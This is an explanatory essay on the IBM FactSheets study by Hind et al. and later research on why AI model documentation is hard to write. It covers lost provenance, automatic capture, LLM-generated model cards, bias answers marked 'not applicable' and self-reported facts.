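# Hind et al. (2020) on what makes AI models hard to document

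## What the researchers did and whom they asked

A FactSheet is a document in which the makers of an AI model or service describe its purpose and how they built, tested and deployed it. Researchers at IBM proposed the form in 2018. A year later, seven IBM researchers, most of whom had helped write the proposal, studied what happens when working developers try to fill one in. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) interviewed six data scientists, ran two writing exercises with developers from their own company, and talked less formally with more than a dozen other people who specify, build, test, deploy or monitor AI systems. They posted the paper in November 2019. The following spring, Hind and colleagues published an eight-page version under the same title in the Extended Abstracts of CHI 2020, the companion volume to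 the main conference on human-computer interaction.

Documentation is an old problem in software. It costs money to write and maintain, developers tend to leave it until last, and their colleagues often read the source code instead. Reading the code mostly doesn't work for a trained model, because the model's behaviour depends on its training data, and the code reveals little about that data. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals, employers and courts use models that somebody else built, and some companies offer models in catalogues for anyone to reuse.

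### FactSheets, model cards and datasheets

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets a given standard or regulation. These declarations are common in industries such as telecommunications and transport. Suppliers often issue them voluntarily and run the tests themselves, whereas certification, as Arnold and colleagues use the term, is mandatory and needs an outside tester. They wanted FactSheets to start out voluntary too, and hoped that competition and peer pressure would spread them, as happened with the Energy Star label on appliances. They thought third-party certification might come later, but probably only where the stakes are very high or regulators are already involved.

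The 2018 FactSheet proposal grouped the contents under purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the record of which data, settings and versions produced the model). Its two worked examples were for fictitious services, one that verified fingerprints and one that found trending topics, so it remained unclear whether a developer could write a FactSheet for a real product.

Several research groups were proposing documents of this sort at about the same time, and the documents differ mainly in what they describe. A datasheet covers only a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the name from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions run from why somebody created the dataset, through how they collected and cleaned it, to who will maintain it.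 A model card covers a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, defined it as a one- or two-page record with sections including intended use, metrics, evaluation data and ethical considerations. They cared most that developers report performance separately for different groups of people, such as age groups or skin types, and for combinations of those groups.

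A FactSheet has a wider scope than either. Arnold and colleagues designed it for the finished AI service, a function that customers call over the internet and that may contain many models. A speech translation service, for example, needs one model to recognise the words, one to translate them and one to speak the result. Good model cards for all three would not show whether the service is safe, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

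Hind and colleagues extend the definition to a model or a service and tie it to the AI lifecycle, the stages from a model's specification through data preparation, training and testing to deployment and monitoring. At different stages, the business owner supplies the intended use, the people who prepare the data supply the datasets and cleaning steps, and those who train the model supply results on bias and robustness. Anyone who supplies facts is a producer, often the data scientist who built the model, and anyone who reads the FactSheet to do a task is a consumer, such as a tester, business manager or regulator. When the model changes, its producers write a new FactSheet and leave the old one unchanged.

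The proposals also differ on automation. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in nearly all of a FactSheet while developers built and ran the service. Gebru and colleagues ruled out automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to answer the questions by hand, reflect on what they were doing, and perhaps do it differently. This disagreement about the purpose of documentation matters for the IBM study because much of the developers' enthusiasm rested on the hope of automation.

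By late 2019 there were plenty of formats, but Hind and colleagues knew of no developers who had adopted any of them for regular work. They also knew of no published study of what developers need from AI documentation or what they find hard about it. Datasheets had seen some use, though most of it was still short of regular adoption. In the January 2020 version of their paper, Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM itself had begun to pilot datasheets inside product teams, and that some academics had released datasets with datasheets attached. Gebru's team had also tried out their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies.

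Model cards, at least, have since become common. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 analysis, drew on about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But when Bhat and Coursey (2023) compared published documentation with the template of Mitchell and colleagues, they found that most development teams used the name "model card" without providing meaningful and comprehensive documentation. Low adoption prompted the IBM researchers to ask developers in 2019 what makes these documents hard to write, and the question is still relevant now that model cards are widely used.

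### The six interviews

The interviews were semi-structured: the interviewer worked from a set of topics but followed up on what participants said. They covered how people documented their models at the time and what they might use a FactSheet for. Four of the six participants were data scientists, one was a research scientist and one was a machine learning intern. Half worked in the researchers' own research and development organisation and half outside it, though Hind and colleagues do not specify whether "outside" means other firms or other parts of IBM. Participants had been in their current roles for between four months and twenty years.

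Two of the six described working with models whose history they could not see. One data scientist had a model from an outside source that scored badly on new test data, and wanted to know what decisions had gone into it. The research scientist had to test models without access to the original data, and would have liked a way to compare the distributions of the new and original data. A FactSheet could have helped both if the original developers had recorded the relevant details.

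Two others needed to explain models to someone else. The intern had to justify the choice of one model over the alternatives to a supervising data scientist, and wrote long reports giving key metrics for each candidate. A second data scientist reported to a business manager with no background in statistics. Hind and colleagues concluded that a FactSheet might need one view for readers who know statistics and another for everyone else.

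The remaining two wanted documentation closer to their tools. One wanted a summary of key facts inside the Jupyter notebook (a file that mixes code, results and notes) where the developer builds the model, so that other researchers could reproduce the work. The other wanted the FactSheet connected to the testing software, with advice on how to fix any problems found in testing. That would make the FactSheet a diagnostic tool, which goes well beyond anything in the 2018 proposal.

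Three of the six also wanted to compare models, which works only if different producers record the same facts in the same way.

These interviews are useful mainly for the variety they revealed. People with much the same job produced documentation in some cases and used it in others, so the interviewees can't be neatly divided into technical authors and lay readers. But all six came from data science. FactSheets are also meant to serve managers, testers and compliance staff, whose needs the study covers, if at all, only through second-hand descriptions and the informal conversations.

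### The two writing exercises

For the first exercise, Hind and colleagues recruited nine developers from within IBM, whose models differed in type and field of application. They explained the idea of a FactSheet to each developer and provided a sample with 39 questions and answers, based on the list by Arnold and colleagues. They then asked each developer to write a FactSheet for one of their own models, as if for a marketplace where users search for models, compare them and choose one for their task. Developers could add or drop facts.

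The 39 questions vary enormously in how much work they demand. "Do you use synthetic data?" takes a word, and "When were the models last updated?" takes a date. Others would keep a careful person busy for days: "Was the service checked for robustness against adversarial attacks?", for example, or "How could this service be attacked or abused?" At least one, "What are the characteristics of the development team?", leaves it unclear what a good answer would even look like. (The questions refer to a "service" because all nine developers had deployed their models as services.)

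For the second exercise, the researchers gave six of the nine developers a much shorter form, keeping the same marketplace setting. They chose its ten questions from those that had recurred often in the first round. Each developer answered them in a one-hour session with one of the researchers. The first question is "What is this model for?" and the last is, from the developer's experience, "in what circumstances does the model perform poorly?" Afterwards the researcher went through the finished FactSheet with the developer and asked why each piece of information was there.

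In those conversations, developers tended to follow the conventions of their own field. One who had built a translation model, for example, thought it important to give its BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. Developers also knew their models so well that they often left out things a less informed reader would need.

The developers appreciated the shorter form. They still found it difficult and time-consuming.

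This is one of the more informative results in the paper, although Hind and colleagues give it only a sentence. If the form's length were the main obstacle, cutting three quarters of the questions should have removed most of the trouble. The conditions also favored these six people, who had already documented a model once and had a researcher sitting beside them. They still struggled, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the questions themselves and in finding or deciding on the answers.

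This comparison has limits, partly because some of the ten questions combine several. The one on performance metrics covers accuracy, bias, robustness, performance when the type of input changes, and anything else the developer thinks appropriate, so the work probably fell by less than the number of questions. Hind and colleagues also report no timings for either form, and they had no separate group who saw only the short one. Still, the comparison is evidence against the view that a shorter questionnaire would solve the problem. Later work by three of the same researchers fits with this. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) followed a healthcare organisation whose staff designed their own templates around their readers' needs. Collecting the information for a single FactSheet still took between 6 and 24 hours.

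### Reception, and the limits of the method

All nine developers in the exercises and five of the six interviewees considered FactSheets valuable. The exception was the most senior interviewee, who already had well-established ways of working. This is only one person, but the reason is believable, since someone who has spent years building a private system for tracking models gains less from a common one and has more to give up.

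I would not read much into the approval of the other fourteen.

The researchers had proposed the documentation form themselves, several of the respondents worked for the same company, and respondents could call documentation a good idea without committing to write any. Hind and colleagues note that the form appealed to respondents partly because they believed software could automatically capture much of what matters about a model. Developers who expected to do most of the work by hand might have been less enthusiastic.

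The reports of difficulty are more credible, because researchers who want their format to succeed have little reason to invent trouble with it. These developers also had a sample to copy and colleagues to ask, so if they got stuck, developers with less help probably would too.

The method has other weaknesses. All nine developers in the exercises came from one company. The November 2019 text does not describe a coding procedure, in which researchers label passages of their notes or transcripts and count or compare the labels. An outsider therefore cannot check how the researchers got from what people said to the findings. The researchers mostly write that "some", "several" or "most" participants had a given problem. They also mix in remarks from the informal conversations, without always making clear where each observation came from.

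Hind and colleagues call the work formative research, meaning early research to guide a design, and it holds up well as that. It can show that some competent developers have certain difficulties when documenting their own models, and it can suggest what to build or test next. It cannot establish how common each difficulty is across the industry, which one matters most, or whether FactSheets help their readers, since nobody in the exercises had to choose or test a model using a FactSheet that somebody else had written.

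Later studies addressed some of these limitations. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners in a range of organisations about the obstacles to documenting machine learning systems. Piorkowski and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved with four real models over three months, analysed the interviews for common themes, and asked actual consumers to judge the finished FactSheets. However, they too were studying a method they had helped to design.

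## Facts that are lost during development

For one of the FactSheets in their study, Hind and colleagues needed to know how a data scientist had transformed a model's training data. The original table had only 25 columns and 1,000 rows, the transformed table had 12 columns, and the data scientist was still available. Even so, recovering the steps took several hours over two days, until the Python notebook with the code was found.

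The search would have been harder with a larger dataset, and might have failed if the data scientist had left. Other developers in the study had also forgotten how they transformed their data, or which hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) they had tried before the final model. Hind and colleagues don't count these cases, but they were struck by how quickly developers forgot the details.

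A consumer may need these details. Anyone who runs the model on new data has to prepare that data in the same way, and a tester looking for bias will want to know which columns the data scientist removed and why. Fieldwork by Passi and Jackson provides some evidence of the same problem elsewhere. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, reports that the teams in this fieldwork had not properly documented how they constructed a model's input features or chose its metrics. Evaluation results became ambiguous, and the teams had trouble explaining what their models produced.

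### Why the records are scattered

The people who supply the facts do different jobs and use different tools. A business manager may plan in one program while a data scientist works in a notebook. Other facts come up in meetings between senior managers, where no development tool is running.

According to Hind and colleagues, most of these potential facts go unnoticed, and people notice others but soon forget them. A few end up in a notebook, a risk management system or some other tool, but these tools aren't connected. In the two-day example, the transformations were in a notebook, but nothing linked the model to it. Better memory or more careful note-taking would therefore solve only part of the problem, because people also need to be able to find the notes.

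### Posting facts to a shared repository

Hind and colleagues recommend recording each fact immediately, in the tool where it arises. The tool should do this automatically where possible. Otherwise, it should at least let the user write and post a line of text without leaving the tool.

The tools would then send their facts through an open API, a published set of commands that any program can use. These commands would register a model, post a fact about it and retrieve facts for monitoring or reporting. Hind and colleagues suggest putting a publish-subscribe system behind the API, so that a tool can send out a message without specifying which programs will receive it. One receiver would be a FactSheet repository, which stores the facts from all the tools.

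Suppose a data scientist at a bank is preparing a table of loan applicants and deletes the column for years in current job because 40% of the entries are blank. An add-on in the notebook detects the deletion, records the column name, the time and the dataset version, and prompts for a reason. The data scientist types "too many missing values". The add-on sends all this to a repository, which stores it under the model's registered name. Six months later, a tester requests the model's FactSheet. The software retrieves the facts filed under that name and lists the deletion and the reason for it in the section on training data, so nobody has to look for the notebook.

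A single system with every tool built in could do the same job. Hind and colleagues accept that it is possible but expect it to put unacceptable limits on which tools an organisation can use and how its people work. With an open interface, the bank could keep its existing notebooks and risk software, and add a new tool later without rebuilding everything else. However, somebody has to connect each tool, and the tools have to describe facts in compatible ways. Hind and colleagues recommend the design but report no test of it.

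### What software can record

In the example, the add-on captures the deletion, but the data scientist has to supply the reason. Software can record what happens inside it, such as the version of a model, the settings of a training run or an accuracy score. It cannot infer from these what the business owner wants the model for or when people should not use it. Only people know those facts until somebody writes them down, and writing them well is also difficult.

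The hope of automation made up much of the FactSheet's appeal, understandably, because the producer does the work of documentation while other people get most of the benefit. Automatic capture would remove much of that work, but mainly for facts that are already fairly easy to obtain, such as the usual accuracy measures, which many platforms could already compute in 2019.

Published documentation is similarly uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards for eleven kinds of content. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while several other kinds appeared in fewer than half.

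Even data transformations are hard to capture, although they happen inside software. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) reports that some existing tools analyse a script and record mainly which machine learning libraries it used, without following what happened to the data. Its experiments also showed that tracing every cell's history uses a lot of memory and slows down the capture. This would hardly matter for a table of 1,000 rows, but many training datasets are far larger.

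### IBM's product

IBM later sold a version of the idea. Dobrin (2020) announced that the company would add automatic documentation from its FactSheet research to Watson Studio, its software for data scientists, during 2021. The product, AI Factsheets, came out in January 2022. IBM said in *Introducing AI Factsheets* (2022) that it would free data scientists from writing lengthy documentation. Its Python library could capture training scores and the input schema, which is the structure of the data a model expects.

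The product follows the 2019 proposal quite closely in some respects. Before any model exists, a business user can open a "use case", a record of the need for a model, and state the model's purpose there. The intended use therefore comes from the right person at the right time. Once somebody registers a model, the software automatically adds to its factsheet whenever anyone updates, deploys, tests or evaluates it. The software captures even a revised tag or description, according to IBM's *Tracking models with AI Factsheets*.

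Most of the gaps in the product's records are at the start of development. The product tracks only the models that somebody adds to a use case, which IBM presents as a way to leave out samples and other insignificant models. A data scientist's rejected attempts could easily be left out too, and they are part of the history that developers in the 2019 study had forgotten. In a notebook, automatic capture begins only after the data scientist starts IBM's client library, so any cleaning done beforehand goes unrecorded. The two-day search might therefore have happened even with the product. IBM lists the input schema and the source of the training data among the contents of a model's factsheet, but no step-by-step history of changes to a table, so a reader would probably see the final 12 columns without learning how they came from the original 25.

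Hind and colleagues wanted each FactSheet to stay as its producers first wrote it, but the factsheet in IBM's product shows only the most recent activity in each category. If a team evaluates a system before release and again in production, the second set of results overwrites the first. Anyone who wants to compare the two has to export a report before that happens.

IBM's product falls between the two designs in openness. According to IBM's *Adding an external model to the model inventory*, customers can register models they built on other companies' platforms and send in details through programming interfaces, provided IBM's monitoring software supports that type of model. But since version 5.3.0, IBM no longer supports AI Factsheets as a separate product, and customers have to use it within watsonx.governance, IBM's larger governance suite, according to IBM's *AI Factsheets*.

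All this comes from IBM's own documentation, which describes the product's functions but gives no measurements, such as how much time the product saves or how complete the resulting factsheets are.

### Prompting data scientists as they work

Another approach is to have people write the documentation but prompt them while they still remember what they did. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool called DocML that showed the standard sections of a model card in a panel beside the notebook. Users could hover over a section title to see a description of what belonged there, and some titles had links to good examples. The tool also linked each section to the code it described, and warned users about empty sections before they exported the card.

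Bhat and colleagues tested DocML on 16 people who had experience with notebooks and had shared at least one model. They randomly assigned eight to use the tool and eight to work without it. They gave everyone a notebook and an incomplete model card, without saying that the card contradicted the notebook in three places. In the first task, participants chose between two models and completed the documentation for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from different features and updated the card. Each task lasted about 20 minutes.

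Three of the eight people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This result is encouraging but tentative, because a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, only two people in the DocML group added anything about ethics.

The tool did not help people find mistakes. With three contradictions per person, each group had 24 chances to correct one. The DocML group corrected nine, and the other group corrected ten.

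DocML had a clearer effect on how people worked. Six of the eight people without it changed the model card but left conflicting notes in the notebook, whereas most DocML users kept the two consistent. Most people without the tool also spent a lot of effort scrolling to find the relevant code, while seven of the eight DocML users reached it through the tool's links. The two-day search involved a similar problem, but DocML's links work inside a notebook, so they would not have helped anybody find the right notebook.

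Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a one-hour session can't show whether such prompts still work after months of use. They had also just reminded both groups what a model card should contain, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the prompts. Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, automated part of the work by putting statistics from a developer's code straight into a card, yet Bhat and colleagues found only one project on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that used it for a published card. They suspect, plausibly, that few developers used it because it offered little help with the sections on intentions, concerns and ethics, which people have to write themselves.

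### Writing the documentation afterwards

Many developers publish models without any documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had a model card, so about a third had none. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) gives a similar figure, with over 31% lacking a card in March 2025. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share without a card at "over 60%" in one place and "over 50%" in another. The first figure is more convincing because it comes from a direct count and is close to the second.

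The missing cards mostly belong to less popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had a card, though the quality was very uneven. Even a model's basic origins are often hard to trace. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of about 1.9 million models on the site had their training datasets listed in the metadata, the labelled fields that software can search. For some of the others, the datasets may be listed in the text of the card.

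Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested whether a language model could write the cards that developers won't. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of 2025. They selected 48 popular models whose cards contained at least 1,000 words of description, and removed those cards. They gave Gemini the remaining files for each model, and the associated research paper if there was one. Gemini had to write a new card from these materials alone, cite a source for each piece of information, and mark a section as having insufficient information when the materials did not cover it.

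Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct. The other 22 had between one and three incorrect sections each. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were claims that went beyond the sources. In one card, for example, Gemini inferred from a model's name that the model specialised in a language. Sometimes the sources disagreed. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the paper gives 80 frequency channels for the audio input and the configuration file gives 128.

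Language models also marked the cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each card with the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. All three models date from 2025, and Gemini was marking its own output. Toma and colleagues did not check by hand whether the sections marked as wrong were wrong, so the 54% is a rough estimate.

The generated cards were also less like the originals in sections that need interpretation. Toma and colleagues scored similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. Recommendations, caveats and the reasons for choosing a dataset averaged between 0.76 and 0.80, compared with about 0.9 for whole cards. The sections that scored highest were often nearly empty in both cards, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean Gemini found much.

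The training datasets section was blank in 3 of the 48 original cards and in 17 of Gemini's versions. For caveats, the number rose from 3 to 12. In many of these cases the developers evidently knew something that was not in the other files. Gemini did better at describing how the developers had prepared the training data, leaving that section blank in 7 cards, compared with 20 of the originals. Part of the improvement came from the tokenizer files, which specify how a language model splits text into pieces, so a generator can be very useful when a fact is in a file that nobody has summarised.

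A language model that generates documentation can't recover a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose the notebook in the two-day example had disappeared and the data scientist had forgotten the work. The model could compare the two tables and identify the missing columns, but not why they were dropped. The data scientist might have dropped a column because it was mostly empty, because it duplicated another or because a lawyer objected, and the final table would look the same in every case. The model would have to leave the reason blank or guess. A newer model than Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably misread fewer sources, but it would have no more evidence about that decision. When Toma and colleagues generated cards without the research papers for the 26 models that had them, the section on why the developers chose their training data was blank in all 26 cards.

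Some unrecorded facts can be recovered from the model itself. Anyone with a suitable test set can measure accuracy again, and Horwitz and colleagues propose working out a model's ancestry and performance from its weights (the numbers set during training) and its relationship to other models. This could fill many gaps in the documentation on Hugging Face, but it would not show what the developers intended or which uses they considered and rejected.

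### Keeping the record current

Facts also go out of date. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2025 and found that documentation had become far more routine since around 2019, when it was often missing or depended on individual enthusiasts. Some companies now count it towards employees' performance targets. But practitioners still struggled to maintain documents as their teams rapidly changed the models, and teams within the same company followed different standards. Documentation was also poorly integrated with other governance tools, much as Hind and colleagues had found in 2019.

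The review cites only two studies on rapid changes and one on unclear responsibility for the documents, too few to show how widespread either problem is. Both are plausible, though, and automatic capture would solve only part of the first. When a team retrains a model, software can replace the accuracy score within seconds. But somebody still has to notice that the paragraph on intended use describes the previous version, which is unlikely if nobody is responsible for the document.

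## Facts that only a person can write

Even someone with clear responsibility for the paragraph on intended use may not know what to put in it. Hind and colleagues use the term "fact authoring" for writing facts that need human judgment, such as a model's purpose and limits. As an extreme case, they cite a checklist that the EU was piloting in 2019. One question was whether developers had identified safety risks from other foreseeable uses of the technology, "including accidental or malicious misuse". In the writing exercises, developers found such facts hard to write, and the quality of their answers varied widely.

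### Limits and level of detail

Developers had trouble describing the conditions in which people should not use their models. An ordinary test set doesn't help much, because it usually resembles the training data. The developer has to imagine other conditions and, ideally, test the model in them.

Before building DocML, Bhat and colleagues examined 132 pieces of published model documentation. They praise Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia warns that the model may perform badly in dark lighting and on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% out of view. Somebody planning to put cameras in a dim car park can act on that. Only 32% of the documents described any situation in which people should not use the model.

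Developers were also unsure how much to write about a model's structure. In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022), one of the 24 interviewees similarly feared producing "a wall of documentation" that nobody would read, but thought that writing too little might mean not properly exploring the model's limits.

For difficulties like these, Hind and colleagues recommend testing the questions on users and rewriting any that people misunderstand. If people understand a question but still answer it badly, the form can include hints or examples of good answers. The PeopleNet card would be a useful example for the developer of another image model, because it shows that object size and lighting belong in the answer. But somebody would still have to test the other model to find out at what object size it starts to fail.

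### Bias marked "not applicable"

Most developers in the exercises assumed that bias would not be an issue for their models, even when further questions from the researchers showed that it might be. Their FactSheets stated that the question was not applicable. Hind and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the right answer, but want developers to think before giving it. They attribute the problem mainly to inexperience, and say that AI developers in their other conversations also knew little about how bias might show up in their work.

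Hind and colleagues suspected that even developers who knew how to measure bias might settle for another inadequate answer, that the training data contains no protected variables (characteristics such as sex or race that discrimination law covers). Bhat and colleagues later found a real case, in which a company wrote in its card that it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model" and gave no further detail.

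An invented example shows what this answer can hide. A company trains a model to shortlist job applicants, using its managers' past decisions. The developer deletes the column for sex but keeps one that records whether the applicant has ever taken a career break of more than a year. Then 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men have taken such a break. The model shortlists 30% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one.

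| Shortlisted applicants (invented figures) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 180 of 600 | 270 of 900 |
| Career break | 40 of 400 | 10 of 100 |
| All applicants | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The developer can truthfully write that the model uses no protected variable, but women are still less likely to reach the shortlist because career breaks are four times as common among them. Whether this is unfair depends partly on facts that are not in the table. People who have taken breaks might do the job worse, or the managers might have had a habit of rejecting them.

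The developer needs test data that includes the applicants' sex to find the gap. Deleting that column from every copy of the data would therefore leave the bias in place and make it harder to detect. A useful FactSheet entry would give the two shortlisting rates, list career breaks as a likely cause, and state that nobody has checked whether breaks predict performance.

For questions that developers often mark as not applicable, Hind and colleagues suggest a wizard, which is software that leads the user step by step towards a suitable answer. In the hiring example, the steps might cover whom the model makes decisions about, where the past decisions came from, and which inputs differ between women and men. The 2019 paper reports no test of the idea.

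Some evidence suggests that reading stories can help people think of a wider range of harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some participants read short stories about how a healthcare AI system might help or harm its users. Their answers were spread fairly evenly across 17 types of harm, whereas 79.1% of the other participants' answers concerned privacy and well-being. The study measured the variety of harms people could imagine, but a developer also has to find out which of them the model causes.

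### Facts that developers keep back

Several participants in the 2019 study noted that details of their data or models might be proprietary. It is often unclear how to give users enough information to adopt a model without helping competitors. Hind and colleagues refer to COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending that some American courts have used in sentencing.

Hind et al. propose that the producer record the fact and the system redact it for readers who lack permission to see it. This could work well inside a bank, where the risk office has permission and an outside contractor doesn't. It would help less in a public marketplace, which the developers had to imagine in the writing exercises, because almost every reader there would lack permission.

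Redaction also requires the producer to write the fact down somewhere. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who develop generative models (models that produce text, images or sound) and document them on open platforms. One said that some of the training data was under copyright and that distributing it could cause legal trouble. Developers in this position often give basic details, such as the size of the dataset, and leave out anything that might reveal a violation. They have good reason not to record a possible violation at all, even in a document the public can't see.

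Other facts are merely embarrassing. Participants in 2019 were uneasy about documenting anything unflattering about the source of their data, how they had tested the model, or its possible bias. Tang and colleagues found the same reluctance. One developer asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another, at a start-up, believed it was technically possible to measure bias and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but the company had chosen to focus on efficiency, which was easier to market.

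A reader who sees "not applicable" as the answer to the question on bias can't tell which of these problems led to it. The remedies in the 2019 paper suit some of the problems better than others.

| Why the answer is poor | Remedy proposed in 2019 | What the remedy leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| The writer does not know | Clearer questions, hints and examples | Somebody still has to run the missing tests |
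| The writer has not thought about it | Guided questioning | The questions have to raise the right issue |
| The writer may not say | Redaction | Readers without permission learn nothing more |
| The writer prefers not to say | None | The whole problem |

The first two remedies depend on the writer wanting to give a good answer. If the writer is reluctant, a wizard might even make things worse by showing them which awkward facts to word carefully.

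### A trial of examples and questions

Three of the IBM researchers and a colleague from outside the company soon tested two ways of getting better answers. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) first asked 35 data scientists to judge six existing public FactSheets, for models including a breast cancer detector and a weather forecaster. Each person rated three to five sections for nine qualities, such as completeness and supporting evidence. In total they made 125 assessments, covering 30 different sections.

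Raters often gave low scores to the sections on the conditions in which a model performs poorly. On a scale from −2 (very poor) to 2 (very good), these sections averaged about −0.2 for completeness across the five models with enough ratings, compared with about 1.4 for the sections on training data. Three of the five scored below zero for supporting evidence, and the lowest score was −1.4, for a model that classifies the sentiment of a text. Only three to six people rated each of these sections, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. But these were published examples of how to write a FactSheet, so if anything they should have been better than average.

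In the second study, 19 model builders each had 20 minutes to write one section about a model they had recently finished. They wrote for a fictional reader, Carmen, who had six months' experience in data science. Seven worked unaided. Six first received the FactSheets from the earlier study to read, and another six first answered questions about what Carmen would look for and which terms she might not know. Three experts, one of them an author of the paper, then judged the sections on nine qualities. They found no significant difference between the groups on any of the nine, but there were hints that the group that answered questions had done worse.

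I'd hesitate to conclude that examples and questions don't work.

Each group had six or seven people spread over five kinds of section, or little more than one writer per section, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement. The examples were also poor guides to the hardest section, since the raters had already given the examples' descriptions of poor conditions low scores. The questions were about the reader, and none would have led the developer of the hiring model to look at career breaks, so the study did not test the kind of wizard that Hind and colleagues had in mind. Prompts that name the neglected topic may work better, as the small DocML experiment suggested.

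### Weak incentives, or real uncertainty

Better forms would not help much if developers have little reason to fill them in well, and many of the people Chang and Custis interviewed described that situation. Some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation did not count towards their performance reviews or promotion. A start-up founder called documentation a "luxury". A policy manager at a large technology company said that teams found it very hard to see why the questions in a model card were relevant to their work.

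Some interviewees had dealt with this by making documentation compulsory, for example as part of the review before a product launch. That gives developers a reason to write something, but a developer in a hurry can comply by writing "not applicable". Chang and Custis did not measure whether the requirement improved the documents.

Tang and colleagues put more emphasis on doubts about what anyone can know or measure. One developer they interviewed had tested a model for bias with a well-known benchmark because it was easy to run and other people used it, but left out hallucinations because they had rarely seen companies use benchmarks for them. Another would choose to document "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable" factor. A third could state the purpose of a model they had once built to detect empathy in text, but found this impossible for a large language model because people can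 use it for almost anything.

Tang and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, which they read as showing that practitioners generally knew what to document but lacked the time, incentives or support. The contrast seems too sharp, because generative models have made an existing difficulty much larger. Several of Chang and Custis's interviewees also found questions about misuse especially hard, and one explained that "we don't know what we don't know". IBM's developers were already struggling in 2019 to say where their models would fail.

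Some of what developers call unmeasurable can be measured. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have measured toxicity and bias across cultures, which one interviewee had dismissed as "way too hard". Support seems to make a large difference. Another interviewee's company had an ethics team that tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content and helped write the section on bias and limitations. The interviewee said this was the only section the developers had not written themselves. This suggests that companies could reduce some of the uncertainty by paying for expertise. But neither set of interviews can show how much, because developers who would rather not test for bias may prefer to say that it can't be tested.

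### What published model cards leave out

Developers still neglect some topics, according to a December 2025 count of 100 Hugging Face model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas*. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and about 60% covered unsuitable uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs. Interpretability is the only one of these topics below 50%, although the paper states that safety-critical topics often fall below that level. Many cards also mentioned safety, bias or limitations without giving details.

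Developers of less popular models probably do worse. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people check the cards of 500 sentiment classification models, many with very few downloads. They found that 96% of the cards gave no information about bias, risks and limitations.

When a model card has a section on risk, the section often contains nothing specific to the model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found 64,116 cards with such a section in a collection running up to 2024, but about 85% of these lacked substantive information. Removing duplicates reduced the remaining 9,668 cards to 2,672. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described how such duplicates can arise. The interviewee's team had written one disclaimer and pasted it into every card so that nobody could hold them liable.

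*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* criticises generic warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, when developers don't describe any tests or observed failures. Such a warning could apply to any language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A survey that only counts topics would still count it in the developer's favour.

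### Self-reported facts and outside checks

Hind and colleagues end their paper with the open question of whether organisations can report their own facts, or whether standards bodies or certification agencies should report or check them. Some of the data scientists who rated FactSheets in 2020 had a similar concern. When asked what the nine qualities had left out, they suggested whether the information was correct and whether a reader could trust it, which completeness, clarity and good organisation do not guarantee.

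Kadasi and colleagues ran the 500 sentiment models themselves and concluded that about 88% of the developers had overstated their models' performance. The developers may have reported their scores honestly, since testing on easy data can produce a flattering result. But performance is among the simplest facts to record, and developers have less practice reporting bias.

Outside checks are also the most promising way to deal with a writer who prefers not to disclose something. A tester with access to the invented hiring model and a suitable set of applications could find the gap between 22% and 28%, whatever the developer had written. But readers would still depend on the developer's account to learn what the developer intended.

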